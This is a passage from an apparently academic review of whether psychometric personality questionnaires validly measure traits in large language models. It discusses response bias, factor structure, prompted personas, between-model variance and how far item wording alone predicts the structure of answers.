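| Successful psychopathy | −0.57 | 0.41 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| Grandiose entitlement | −0.50 | 0.41 | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Sadistic cruelty | −0.33 | 0.40 | −0.22 | none (no variation) |
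| Entitlement rage | −0.37 | 0.41 | −0.23 | −0.11 |

The items did not form the scales that these totals assume. Peereboom and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the totals that the questionnaires worked for GPT-4, where the signs are right, or raising an alarm about GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage. The values for GPT-3.5 Turbo are also almost identical for four different traits, so a single influence on the whole run may have produced them all.

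It is less clear whether the result counts against traits in the models. Borsboom and colleagues point out that if a trait is highly stable, repeated measurements of one individual will vary mostly because of error and will not fit a latent variable model. They call such a construct locally irrelevant, because it explains differences between individuals but not variation within any one of them. A model with a perfectly stable level of honesty and occasional random slips could therefore produce the disorder Peereboom and colleagues found.

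Peereboom and colleagues partly anticipated this. They accept that researchers cannot validate a questionnaire on one person, and that their analysis fails if a model is more like an individual than a population. They argue that even then, honesty-humility should have its usual negative correlations with the dark traits. But those correlations come from comparing people, and Molenaar's point was that they need not hold within a single person. The study gives good reason not to treat runs of one model as a sample of people, but much weaker evidence about whether the model has a stable disposition.

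In other studies, the answers hardly varied. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 without assigning a character, and most items received the same answer every time. This counts against the simplest version of the view that a score averages over many simulated characters, because sampling from many characters should produce varied answers. The result fits better with the view that the model answers as one assistant persona, although post-training may simply have made one answer very likely for each item, whatever the item is about.

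### Asking the same thing in opposite words

Gupta and colleagues had already found that changing the answer format could change a model's scores. Sühr and colleagues used a stricter form of rewording that is built into most questionnaires. A respondent who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". The researchers defined a respondent's agree bias as

*a* = (mean score on forward items) − (mean score on reverse-keyed items, after reverse scoring)

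The invented chatbot from the first section, which accepted sympathy and rejected insults, has an agree bias of 0. A chatbot that answers 5 to everything has an agree bias of 5 − 1 = 4.

On a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, agree bias averaged close to zero among 1,015,342 people who had taken the test online. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 values were far outside the normal human range (*p* < 0.005). GPT-4's bias exceeded that of 89 percent of the people, which is high but not extraordinary.

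An agree bias of 1.5 means that the forward items alone would give a score 1.5 points higher than the reverse-keyed items alone, on a scale that spans only four points. Sühr and colleagues doubt that a model's "extraversion" can predict anything beyond the questionnaire if it depends so much on which half of the items a researcher uses. They suggest that training on human ratings may be responsible, since raters may have preferred models that agreed with them. Whatever the cause, part of these scores reflects a tendency to agree. The comparison treats each model as one individual, so it doesn't require the rows to represent a population. However, the models date from 2023, and GPT-4's smaller bias suggests that the problem may be less serious in newer ones.

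### Giving one model many characters

Serapio-García and colleagues varied their prompts to create 1,250 simulated respondents per model, combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Each simulated respondent completed two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), plus 11 scales for related matters such as aggression, mood, values and creativity. Each model gave 523,750 answers in total.

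They then applied tests that psychologists use for human questionnaires. A score that measures extraversion should correlate strongly with another measure of extraversion (convergent validity) and less strongly with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). The researchers looked for a correlation of at least 0.60 between matching scales and required it to exceed the correlations with non-matching scales by at least 0.40 on average.

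| Model | Training | Average correlation between matching scales | Average lead over non-matching scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | base | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | base | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | instruction-tuned | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | instruction-tuned | 0.28 | 0.09 |
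| GPT-3.5 Turbo | instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Every base model failed, and larger instruction-tuned models generally did better than smaller ones. Reliability followed a similar pattern. Alpha for the base model PaLM 62B ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, while reliability for its instruction-tuned version averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. As in people, agreeableness in the larger tuned models correlated with low aggression, and extraversion with cheerful mood. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated 0.74 with valuing achievement and 0.73 with valuing conformity.

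The discriminant results are less impressive than they look. GPT-4o's matching scales correlated at 0.90, which was 0.48 higher than its non-matching scales, so the non-matching scales still had an average absolute correlation of about 0.42. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the figure is 0.56. In humans, the Big Five traits correlate only weakly with one another. The biographies may partly explain the difference. One describes a 32-year-old who lives with his parents, plays video games all day and eats only takeout. A model playing him will probably score lower on both conscientiousness and extraversion. The correlations between traits therefore depend partly on which biographies were used.

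The researchers gave three reasons for not relying on factor analysis. They were using existing questionnaires rather than building new ones. They acknowledged that repeating the same biographies with different instructions does not produce the random variation between individuals that factor analysis needs. Their most important reason was that they scored each trait as a simple average of its items, so they saw no need to check the factor structure as long as the scores were reliable and correlated with other measures as expected.

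That last reason is acceptable if the aim is only to predict one set of outputs from another. It is weaker support for calling the scores measurements of a trait, because a trait is supposed to explain why the items belong together. The admitted limitation of the biographies also affects the correlations, not just factor analysis. The 1,250 rows contain only 50 characters, each under 25 wordings, so a correlation across all the rows combines differences between characters with effects of wording, just as the pooled figure of −0.2 combined two kinds of variation. The five answer formats had parallel versions for every questionnaire, so a format that pushed answers upward on one could do the same on the other. This can't fully explain the larger models' results, since a general upward push would also raise the correlations between non-matching scales.

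With these reservations, the researchers tried a factor analysis on the 13 models whose data were suitable. For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72 percent of the items belonged to the factor that human data would predict. For Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, fewer than 45 percent did.

Sühr and colleagues made factor structure their main test. They gave the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the BFI, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, using 100 biographies of the same kind. In one condition each item had a fresh context, and in the other the context included the model's earlier answers. No model's answers formed five clear groups of items in either condition. GPT-4 came closest and partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items. In a formal test of the full five-factor model, the CFI was at most 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 0.58 for GPT-4. Values of 0.95 or more count as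 acceptable.

People did not reach that level either, with a CFI of 0.71 on a slightly different questionnaire. When the researchers tested one trait at a time, GPT-4 scored 0.78 and people 0.79. Dividing each trait into three narrower parts raised the human CFI to 0.90, which is close to acceptable, but lowered GPT-4's to 0.55. When the researchers also added a factor for the habit of agreeing, human data reached or very nearly reached an acceptable fit, while no model's answers yielded a solution. A hundred rows is a small sample for 60 items, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the lack of five clear groups is a large difference from human data.

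The usual reliability figures looked good despite the poor fit. Llama 2 had an average alpha of 0.94 when it could see its earlier answers, higher than the human 0.87, although its CFI for single traits was only 0.49. A shared response bias could explain that combination. Sühr and colleagues could not tell why Serapio-García and colleagues had obtained better results. They suggested that the 300-item questionnaire may suit models better, or that the PaLM models may be better at imitating a range of people.

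### What success with prompted characters shows

Serapio-García and colleagues also specified the personality directly, using 104 adjectives and qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to set a trait at one of nine levels. In 11 of the 12 models tested this way, the requested level correlated with the questionnaire score at 0.80 or higher on average. Flan-PaLM 540B's scores moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4 between the lowest and highest settings. When the prompt set all five traits at once, the scores of Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still moved by at least 2.5 points on average for each trait. The prompts had much less effect on small models. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness rose only from 2.88 to 3.52 when all five traits were set together.

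Scores on different questionnaires might agree only because they all come from questionnaires, so the researchers also had the largest model of each family write social media posts as the same characters. A separate program then estimated personality from the posts. These estimates had an average correlation of 0.67 with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

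This shows that a character description affects more than answers on rating scales, but it doesn't require a trait underlying both the questionnaire answers and the posts. Suppose the trait level set in the prompt correlates 0.90 with the questionnaire scores and 0.75 with the posts, roughly as reported. If the prompt is the only connection between the scores and the posts, they should correlate 0.90 × 0.75, or about 0.68. That is almost exactly what the researchers observed, so a model that followed the same description twice could produce their result. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the prompts ranged from extremely low to extremely high levels of each trait, whereas most people are near the middle, and a wider range usually makes correlations larger.

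The favorable results show that large instruction-tuned models can take a description of a person, work out what such a person would say about many other things, and remain consistent across hundreds of separate prompts. A preference for certain answer labels could not produce this, so the crudest version of the text-statistics reading fails for these models, although the similar meanings of the items could still explain much of the consistency. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms behind instruction following and language comprehension also help models emulate personality, which would explain why the results improved with size and tuning. A high reliability figure in this design therefore partly measures how well a model can play the person described.

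The evidence on prompted scores favors the simulated-character reading. If a few adjectives can move one model's score to near either end of the extraversion scale, the score describes the character in the prompt. It reveals little about the assistant persona, which the prompt has replaced. It also doesn't show whether the model adds something of its own to every character. The 1,250 simulated respondents could help test this, because every model received the same biographies in the same wordings. If one model's characters were consistently more agreeable than another's, the biographies could not explain the difference. The validity tests could not detect such a difference because they compared characters within one model at a time.

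## Do differences in score between models reflect a trait?

Comparing different models avoids the problems of treating one model's runs or characters as a group. Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to their 56 models, without assigning them characters, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. The models' answers differed widely, mostly because some models chose one end of the scale more readily than others, whatever the item was about.

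### Separating a trait from a response bias

In the reflective model, *ε* covered everything other than the trait that affects an answer. Meyer and colleagues take response bias out of *ε* and give it a term of its own:

*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the raw answer of respondent *i* to item *j*, before any reverse scoring, and *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5). The keying *k*ⱼ is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Respondent *i* has trait level *θ*ᵢ and bias *b*ᵢ, which is positive if the respondent leans towards agreeing.

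Over many items the *ε* terms roughly cancel, which leaves two averages for each respondent:

forward mean: *F* = *θ* + *b*
reverse mean: *R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

A higher *θ* raises the forward mean and lowers the reverse mean, while a higher *b* raises both. Across respondents, the covariance of the two means is therefore

Cov(*F*, *R*) = Cov(*θ* + *b*, −*θ* + *b*) = *σ*²(*b*) − *σ*²(*θ*)

where *σ*² is the variance of each quantity. If respondents differ more in the trait than in bias, the covariance is negative, and so is the correlation. If they differ more in bias, both are positive. When *θ* and *b* are also unrelated to each other, as Meyer and colleagues assume, the correlation *ρ* gives the share of this variance that comes from bias, which is (1 + *ρ*)/2. A correlation of −1 means no bias at all, and a correlation of 0 means equal amounts of trait and bias.

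For a single respondent, the same two averages give a trait estimate of *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2 and a bias estimate of (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*. Suppose a chatbot's raw answers average 4.2 on the forward items for agreeableness and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. It mostly agrees both that it sympathizes with others and that it insults people.

- Trait estimate: 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2
- Bias estimate: (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0

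The agreeableness score would be 4.2 using only the forward items and 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 using only the reverse-keyed items. The difference, 2.0, is the agree bias that Sühr and colleagues calculated, and it is always twice *b*.

### People and models on the same 300 items

The correlations between forward and reverse means had opposite signs in people and models on all five traits.

| Respondents | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
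|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |
| All 56 models | +0.73 | +0.64 | +0.81 | +0.61 | +0.68 |
| 51 models, without those that gave one answer throughout | +0.63 | +0.57 | +0.74 | +0.55 | +0.59 |

By the formula above, bias accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the variance between people and 81 to 90 percent of the variance between models. Without the five models that gave the same answer to every item, bias still accounts for roughly 78 to 87 percent of the variance between models.

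Reverse-keyed items cancel some of the bias, so bias need not make up 81 to 90 percent of the differences in the final scores. If *p* is the proportion of reverse-keyed items, the final score is *θ* + (1 − 2*p*)*b*, apart from noise. The neuroticism scale has 33 forward and 27 reverse-keyed items, so *p* is 0.45 and only a tenth of the bias remains in the score. The chatbot with a bias of 1.0 would gain 0.1 points on that scale and a full point on a scale with only forward items. The finding therefore gives most reason to doubt profiles from questionnaires with few reverse-keyed items, which researchers often give to models.

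A balanced questionnaire cancels the bias, but little difference between models then remains. Meyer and colleagues found that the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits. The remaining differences may not reflect personality either. A model that can't tell forward items from reverse-keyed ones gets a trait estimate of exactly 3, the midpoint, while a model that reads the items properly can score higher or lower. Two models could therefore differ in "agreeableness" because one understands the items better.

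### Model size and behavioral tasks

Among the 46 open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the bias fell only slightly with size. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, and was not statistically significant for any trait. *The Unsampled Truth*, a 2026 study of 13 tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters, likewise found that the effects of the prompt often outweighed the meaning of the items, and that greater size did not eliminate this problem.

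The ten proprietary models that Meyer and colleagues tested in April and May 2026, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, were less biased than the open models. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about double on openness and extraversion. This comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because random slips inflate an individual person's measured bias. Averaged over all the questionnaires and tasks that allowed the comparison, the bias was 0.23 for proprietary models, 0.48 for open models and 0.09 for the average person. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, but the difference suggests that results from small open models may not carry over to the assistants most people use.

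Meyer and colleagues also gave the models 24 measures of risk preference, which 1,507 people had completed in an earlier study. Most were questionnaires, but some were choices between gambles. Gambles can be keyed too, by labeling the risky option B in one problem and A in another. Someone who likes risk will then switch labels, while someone who prefers the label B will choose it both times.

Across all 29 instruments, models appeared less consistent when a higher proportion of items were reverse-keyed. The correlation between that proportion and consistency was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider good reliability. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was near zero, and on one behavioral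 task alpha fell to −0.52.

The equation explains the pattern because, after reverse scoring, bias makes items with the same keying rise together and items with opposite keying move apart. On a balanced instrument these effects roughly cancel, so only the trait can make the items agree. People's answers to different items still agreed on balanced instruments, but the models' answers hardly did. The pattern remained after changes to the answer format, the order of the options or the visibility of earlier items, and after the removal of reverse-keyed items that contained a negation.

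The behavioral evidence is thinner than the questionnaire evidence because the main comparison included only three behavioral tasks. In one of them, the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A model that avoided risk with gains and sought it with losses, as many people do, could therefore appear to prefer one position.

These results favor the text-statistics reading of the differences between models, but they do not show that the models answered at random. Each model's bias was fairly stable within one kind of instrument, so the bias is itself a disposition, though not the one the questionnaire is named after. Some models leaned towards disagreeing, so the bias is not simply flattery of the user.

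### A survey of 244 models

A month after that study, *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reported results from 244 models in 49 families (lines of related models, such as Llama). The same group had argued in *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026) that models' answers don't fully meet any of six criteria of personality. In the new paper, they tested the questionnaires themselves.

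Zierahn and colleagues began with content validity, which is whether the items are relevant to the attribute and cover it adequately for the respondents in question, regardless of how anyone answers. For example, Meyer and colleagues point out that "I like to go to parties" presupposes a body or a will, so it is a sensible item for measuring extraversion in humans but a doubtful one for chatbots. Zierahn and colleagues compared five Big Five questionnaires and found that items adapted for language models could reach a sufficient level of content validity, whereas the original human items did not. They then gave the best questionnaire to all 244 models, which makes bad items a less convincing explanation for the results.

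Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the total variance in scores, a ratio that biologists who study animal behavior call repeatability. If everything else that varied acted as random error, two scores from the same model would correlate at about 0.03, and a researcher would need about 130 scores per model to rank the models with a reliability of 0.80. Even for people's momentary states, Bauditz and colleagues cite repeatability estimates at least six times as high.

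The share of variance due to the model depends on what else varied in the study, so comparisons with other designs are rough. But the share can be larger than this for language models. In a memory experiment with six models, *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) attributed about 49 percent of the variance in recognition accuracy to which model was tested, but only 4 percent of the variance in ratings of how related things were. These figures are imprecise because there were only six models, but they suggest that models can differ greatly in accuracy while giving similar ratings.

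Zierahn and colleagues also found that four of the five dimensions collapsed into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Dimensions that correlate at 0.92 share about 85 percent of their variance, so a profile with five separate numbers would contain much less information than it appears to. They also found that post-trained models scored closer to the socially desirable end than their base versions. We would expect this on the persona reading, because developers train assistants to be helpful, patient and calm all at once. Such training could also help explain the collapse. If some models have received more of it than others, their scores on several traits will rise together even if the traits have nothing else in common.

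### Midpoint scores and desirable profiles

Meyer and colleagues found trait estimates near the midpoint, while Zierahn and colleagues found a shift towards desirable traits. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports results closer to those of Zierahn and colleagues. Models scored higher than people on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and intellect, and their scores were closer together. The models most resembled people on extraversion.

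Response bias can't explain that profile. The study used a 50-item IPIP questionnaire in which eight of the ten items for emotional stability are reverse-scored because they describe worry, moodiness or stress. Answering 5 to every item would give a score of only 1.8 for emotional stability. Answering 1 to every item would give 4.2, but only 2.6 for agreeableness. Neither pattern produces high scores on both traits, so the models must have responded to the items' content.

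The two studies most likely disagree because they tested different models. Half of the models in Meyer and colleagues' study had about 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, and a small model that ignores whether items are reverse-scored will score at the midpoint even if its developer trained it to be kind. The items also differed. Meyer and colleagues kept the original human wording, while Zierahn and colleagues used adapted items. This could matter because a model that can't sensibly answer a question about parties may still have a clear answer to one about how it treats users.

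The two headline percentages, by contrast, are compatible. Meyer and colleagues divided the variance between models into trait and bias, whereas Zierahn and colleagues measured how much of the total variance was between models. Multiplying the percentages together would be wrong because reverse scoring had already removed some of the bias from Zierahn and colleagues' scores.

Meyer and colleagues argue that social desirability cannot be the bias they found, because it would appear as trait variance. A model that gives socially desirable answers agrees with "Sympathize with others' feelings" and disagrees with "Insult people", exactly as an agreeable one does. That is correct, but it also means balanced keying cannot separate agreeableness from a tendency to give the approved answer. The forced-choice questionnaire in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* is a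 better tool for this. It pairs similarly desirable statements about different traits, drawn from a set of 98 IPIP statements. A model then has to choose, for instance, between appearing kind and appearing organized, so it can't improve its whole profile at once.

### Related models are not independent cases

Meyer and colleagues counted Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B as two respondents because they are separately trained systems. That is reasonable, but the two models share a developer and much of their training, whereas 56 people in a sample would usually have had separate upbringings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to agree when both were wrong if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. One pair of Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97 percent of the questions that both missed.

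These relationships are not always public. In the same study, when a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time, although neither company had announced a connection. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapted methods that biologists use for evolutionary trees and recovered many known relationships among 111 open and 45 closed models from their outputs alone. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that even unrelated developers use similar web text, and that some train new models on text that older models wrote.

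Correlation between models in the same family reduces the effective sample size. Under a standard correction, *n* models in families of about *s* members each are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*s* − 1)*r*) independent models, where *r* is the correlation between two members of a family. The 244 models in 49 families average about five per family, so they would be equivalent to about 80 independent models if *r* were 0.5, and about 53 if *r* were 0.9.

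The main result of Meyer and colleagues probably holds after such a correction. If the 56 models are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the agreeableness correlation is +0.42 to +0.75. If they were equivalent to only 20 independent models, the interval would widen to about +0.23 to +0.83, which is still far from the human −0.69. Conclusions about particular traits, or about ten proprietary models from five companies, are less secure.

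Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) handles it with a statistical model that separates what a language's features share with its family from what is particular to that language. The same approach would be useful for personality scores. If developers give their assistants different characters, most of the trait variance should be between developers, and models from one developer should have similar scores even when their sizes differ.

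### A disposition that every model shares

Comparing models cannot detect a disposition that all of them have to the same degree. If three hypothetical models all had an agreeableness of exactly 4 but different biases, any differences in their scores would not reflect differences in agreeableness.

| Model | Trait | Bias | Forward mean | Reverse mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
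| B | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 4 | +0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The correlation between the forward and reverse means is +1, and bias accounts for all of the variance between the models, even though every model is agreeable. Similarly, a between-model share of 3 percent could mean that the models have no agreeableness or that they all have about the same amount.

By the Noba textbook's criteria, such a shared tendency would not be a personality trait, but a company that deploys a chatbot, or a person who argues with one, would still want to know whether the tendency exists. Shared tendencies are also plausible. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions. The paper suggests that overlapping training data and similar post-training may be the reasons, and either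 could make assistants alike in manner too.

To find a disposition that assistants share, researchers need to compare them with something other than assistants. Zierahn and colleagues' study included base models, and scores became more desirable after post-training, which is evidence that assistants have acquired a common way of describing themselves. Meyer and colleagues tested no base models, so their variance figures are not evidence against this. But a change in how assistants describe themselves is not by itself evidence that they behave more considerately.

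Models can differ in how they write even if their Big Five scores are close. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to identify which of five models had written a text. It was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Models from the same family can be much harder to tell apart, and for some pairs in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), accuracy was only modestly above chance. Much of the signal came from word choice, so these differences may be no more than habits of wording.

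Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, found differences between models that are closer to something like character. They analyzed models' ratings of words on 14 scales, including how moral, pleasant or exciting each word is, and divided the variance into what the models agreed on, each model's general lean towards high or low ratings, and its particular reactions to particular words. These particular reactions accounted for 4.8 to 34.0 percent of the variance, depending on the scale, and formed a coherent pattern across scales. Models may therefore differ in how they evaluate things, even after accounting for response bias. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences have consequences outside the rating task.

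## Could the structure of the scores come from word meanings alone?

Someone who agrees with "I talk to a lot of different people at parties" will probably disagree with "I don't talk a lot". Anyone who knows English can predict this without meeting the person, because the two statements have nearly opposite meanings. If meaning determines which answers go together, a language model could reproduce the structure of human personality scores just by learning the language. Social scientists argued about a similar problem in human personality ratings long before language models existed, and software can now estimate how much of the structure the wording predicts.

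### From dictionary words to five dimensions

The Big Five grew out of Allport and Odbert's assumption that language has a word for any important difference between people, which psychologists call the lexical hypothesis. In 1884 Francis Galton estimated that English had at least a thousand words for character, and he noticed that each shared much of its meaning with others. Allport and Odbert's list was too long for anyone to rate a person on every word. Later researchers chose a smaller set, usually a few hundred words, asked people to rate themselves or someone else on each one, and then reduced the ratings to a few dimensions (Cutler and Condon, 2022, *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*). For an influential 1996 study, Saucier and Goldberg collected 899 sets of ratings on 435 adjectives.

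In such ratings, "talkative" and "sociable" may correlate because talkative people seek more company, or because the two words overlap in meaning. The lexical hypothesis predicts both, since a vocabulary that grew out of real differences between people should be organized like those differences. But raters who were merely using their vocabulary consistently could produce the same ratings even if people's behavior had no such organization.

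### Shweder and D'Andrade against traits

The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade defended the second possibility, which they called systematic distortion. They reviewed seven studies in which observers recorded behavior as it happened and later rated the same people from memory. For every pair of behaviors, each study measured how often the two occurred in the same people, how strongly the later ratings correlated, and how similar the names of the behaviors were in meaning. The correlations in the memory ratings matched similarity of meaning well (an average of 0.75) but the recorded behavior poorly (about 0.25). Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that observers forget most of what they see and fill the gaps based on which behaviors are similar in meaning. They accepted that people differ in stable ways, but not that these differences are organized into traits.

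Two behaviors can correlate much more strongly in later ratings than in daily records. In 1931, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb published data he had collected on 30 boys at a summer camp. The correlation between loudly expressing delight or disapproval and talking a lot at the table was only 0.08 in the daily records but 0.92 in the later ratings.

Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits: Fact or Fiction?*, replied that the records were flawed, not the observers' memories. Observers in such studies usually give each act only the label that fits best. A remark recorded as "dominant" scores 1 for dominance and 0 for extraversion, even if it was partly both. If eight people each show a different one of eight behaviors, and each act gets one label, any two behaviors have a correlation of −1/7, or about −0.14, even if their names are nearly synonyms.

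To demonstrate this, Romer and Revelle showed eight graduate students 32 short descriptions of fictional people, such as one of Rick being self-confident at a meeting. Four students chose one of eight labels for each description, and the other four rated each description on all eight labels. All eight students then rated the fictional people from memory.

| Average correlation between | One label per description | Ratings on all eight |
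|---|---|---|
| Immediate record and meaning | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Memory and meaning | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Immediate record and memory | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The single labels reproduced the pattern Shweder and D'Andrade had found. With full ratings, the immediate record already showed the structure, and memory added nothing to it. If meaning affects memory only through the first impression, the correlation between memory and meaning should be 0.71 × 0.91, or about 0.65, which is close to the observed 0.63.

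This is a good answer to the claim about memory, but it doesn't establish that traits exist. The descriptions already contained trait words, and Romer and Revelle had made each fictional person consistent. They also accept that real people might not appear consistent when observers follow them across different situations. Their result places the influence of word meanings earlier, when an observer first decides what to call an act.

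### Predicting answers from the text of the questions

*Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) proposed a semantic theory of survey response, which holds that answers correlate largely because the items overlap in meaning. A person who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will say the same of "Tomorrow is Tuesday", and the researchers suspected that many questionnaires contain less obvious versions of this. They scored how similar each pair of items was using two kinds of software, one that had learned word relations from newspapers, business magazines and press releases, and one that used a dictionary-like database. They then checked how much of the variance in the correlations between people's answers these scores explained.

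| Survey | Respondents | Meaning alone | Meaning plus each item's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 1,649 | 79% | 86% |
| Leadership, motivation and work outcomes | 255 | 53% | 68% |
| Several leadership and motivation scales | 981 | 47% | 87% |
| Big Five (NEO-FFI, 60 items) | 5,332 | 0.4% | not reported |

The paper's summary gives a range of 60 to 86 percent for the surveys other than the personality test. The higher figures depend partly on information the researchers supplied about which scale each item belongs to. They also had to supply some of the minus signs, because the software scored "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar.

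On the personality test the software predicted almost nothing, although the students' answers clearly showed five factors. Arnulf and colleagues had expected this because writers of personality tests often avoid items that merely repeat one another. Later studies suggest that the result was also at least partly due to the software of 2014 being too crude for the task.

Cutler and Condon used a newer language model, DeBERTa, which can fill in missing words. They put each of the 435 adjectives from the 1996 study into a sentence of the form "Those close to me say I have a ___ ___ and gloomy personality". For each adjective, the model computed 1,024 numbers to represent what belonged in the blanks. Cutler and Condon correlated these numbers across adjectives, as earlier researchers had done with people's ratings, and extracted the main dimensions.

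Cutler and Condon compared the dimensions with those in the human ratings using a congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two dimensions have the same pattern of loadings. The first three dimensions roughly correspond to agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, with coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. The second and third fall slightly short of fair similarity, which is 0.85 to 0.94 by the convention they cite. Neuroticism and openness hardly appeared, and none of the 18 language models they tried recovered either as a separate dimension. Word meanings, as these models represent them, therefore yielded about three of the five traits.

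Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales From Text Alone*, trained a model called SurveyBot3000 to predict these correlations from the wording of the items. In a preregistered test on new items, its predictions correlated 0.59 with the observed correlations between items and 0.84 with those between whole scales, which correspond to about 35 and 71 percent of the variance. Predictions for scales are probably better because errors on single items tend to cancel out. SurveyBot3000 was also trained on human survey correlations, so its success does not come only from ordinary text.

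Other recent results vary with the method. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) tested models that process two items together, and found that some models' similarity scores predicted human correlations much better than others'. In *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) sorted 2,818 trait adjectives into six clusters by meaning and did not get the Big Five. The tightest cluster contained words such as "unlovable", "unattractive" and "incompetent", which share a negative tone and often a prefix. When they sorted the 300 IPIP-NEO items into five clusters, none matched extraversion. These failures may come partly from the method, because it puts each word in exactly one cluster, while factor analysis allows a word to reflect several dimensions.

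In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) compared a factor analysis of item meanings with the answers of 874,434 people to a 50-item IPIP questionnaire. The similarity in meaning between two items had a correlation of 0.46 with the correlation between people's answers to them. Congruence between the meaning-based factors and the human factors ranged from 0.92 for openness to 0.52 for agreeableness. Openness was the best match here but one of the worst for Cutler and Condon, so we shouldn't conclude that language contains some particular traits and lacks others. The evidence is stronger that wording predicts a substantial part, but not all, of the structure of human personality scores.

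### The argument about language models

These results support an argument against treating a human-like structure as evidence of traits in a model:

1. When people answer a personality questionnaire, their answers to some items go together, and psychologists summarize this pattern as traits.
2. The wording of the items predicts much of the pattern.
3. Language models learn from text which statements are similar, opposed or unrelated.
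4. A model whose answers respect these relations will reproduce much of the human pattern, whether or not it has traits.
5. A human-like pattern in a model's scores is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model has traits.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) directly supports the third premise. It examined how Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, represents traits internally. The researchers derived each trait's representation separately, from contrasting examples of behavior, yet the relations among the representations matched a structure that others had found in millions of human ratings. The researchers concluded that any capable system that learns from human language would probably acquire the same structure.

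The fourth premise is easiest to see with prompted characters. Suppose a prompt gives a character some level of talkativeness *c*, and the model answers each item *j* according to how closely the item's meaning is related to talkativeness, *s*ⱼ:

*x*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ*c* + *ε*ⱼ

This has the same form as the reflective model, *x* = *λθ* + *ε*. If *s* is 0.8 for one item and 0.7 for another, and all the variables have a variance of 1, the two answers will correlate at 0.56 across characters. A factor analysis would produce an extraversion factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, but the loadings would be similarities in meaning, and the latent variable would be a word in the prompt.

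This could explain much of the consistency that Serapio-García and colleagues found when they gave one model many characters. That possibility favors combining the simulated-character and text-statistics readings of those scores.

### Testing the argument on models without assigned characters

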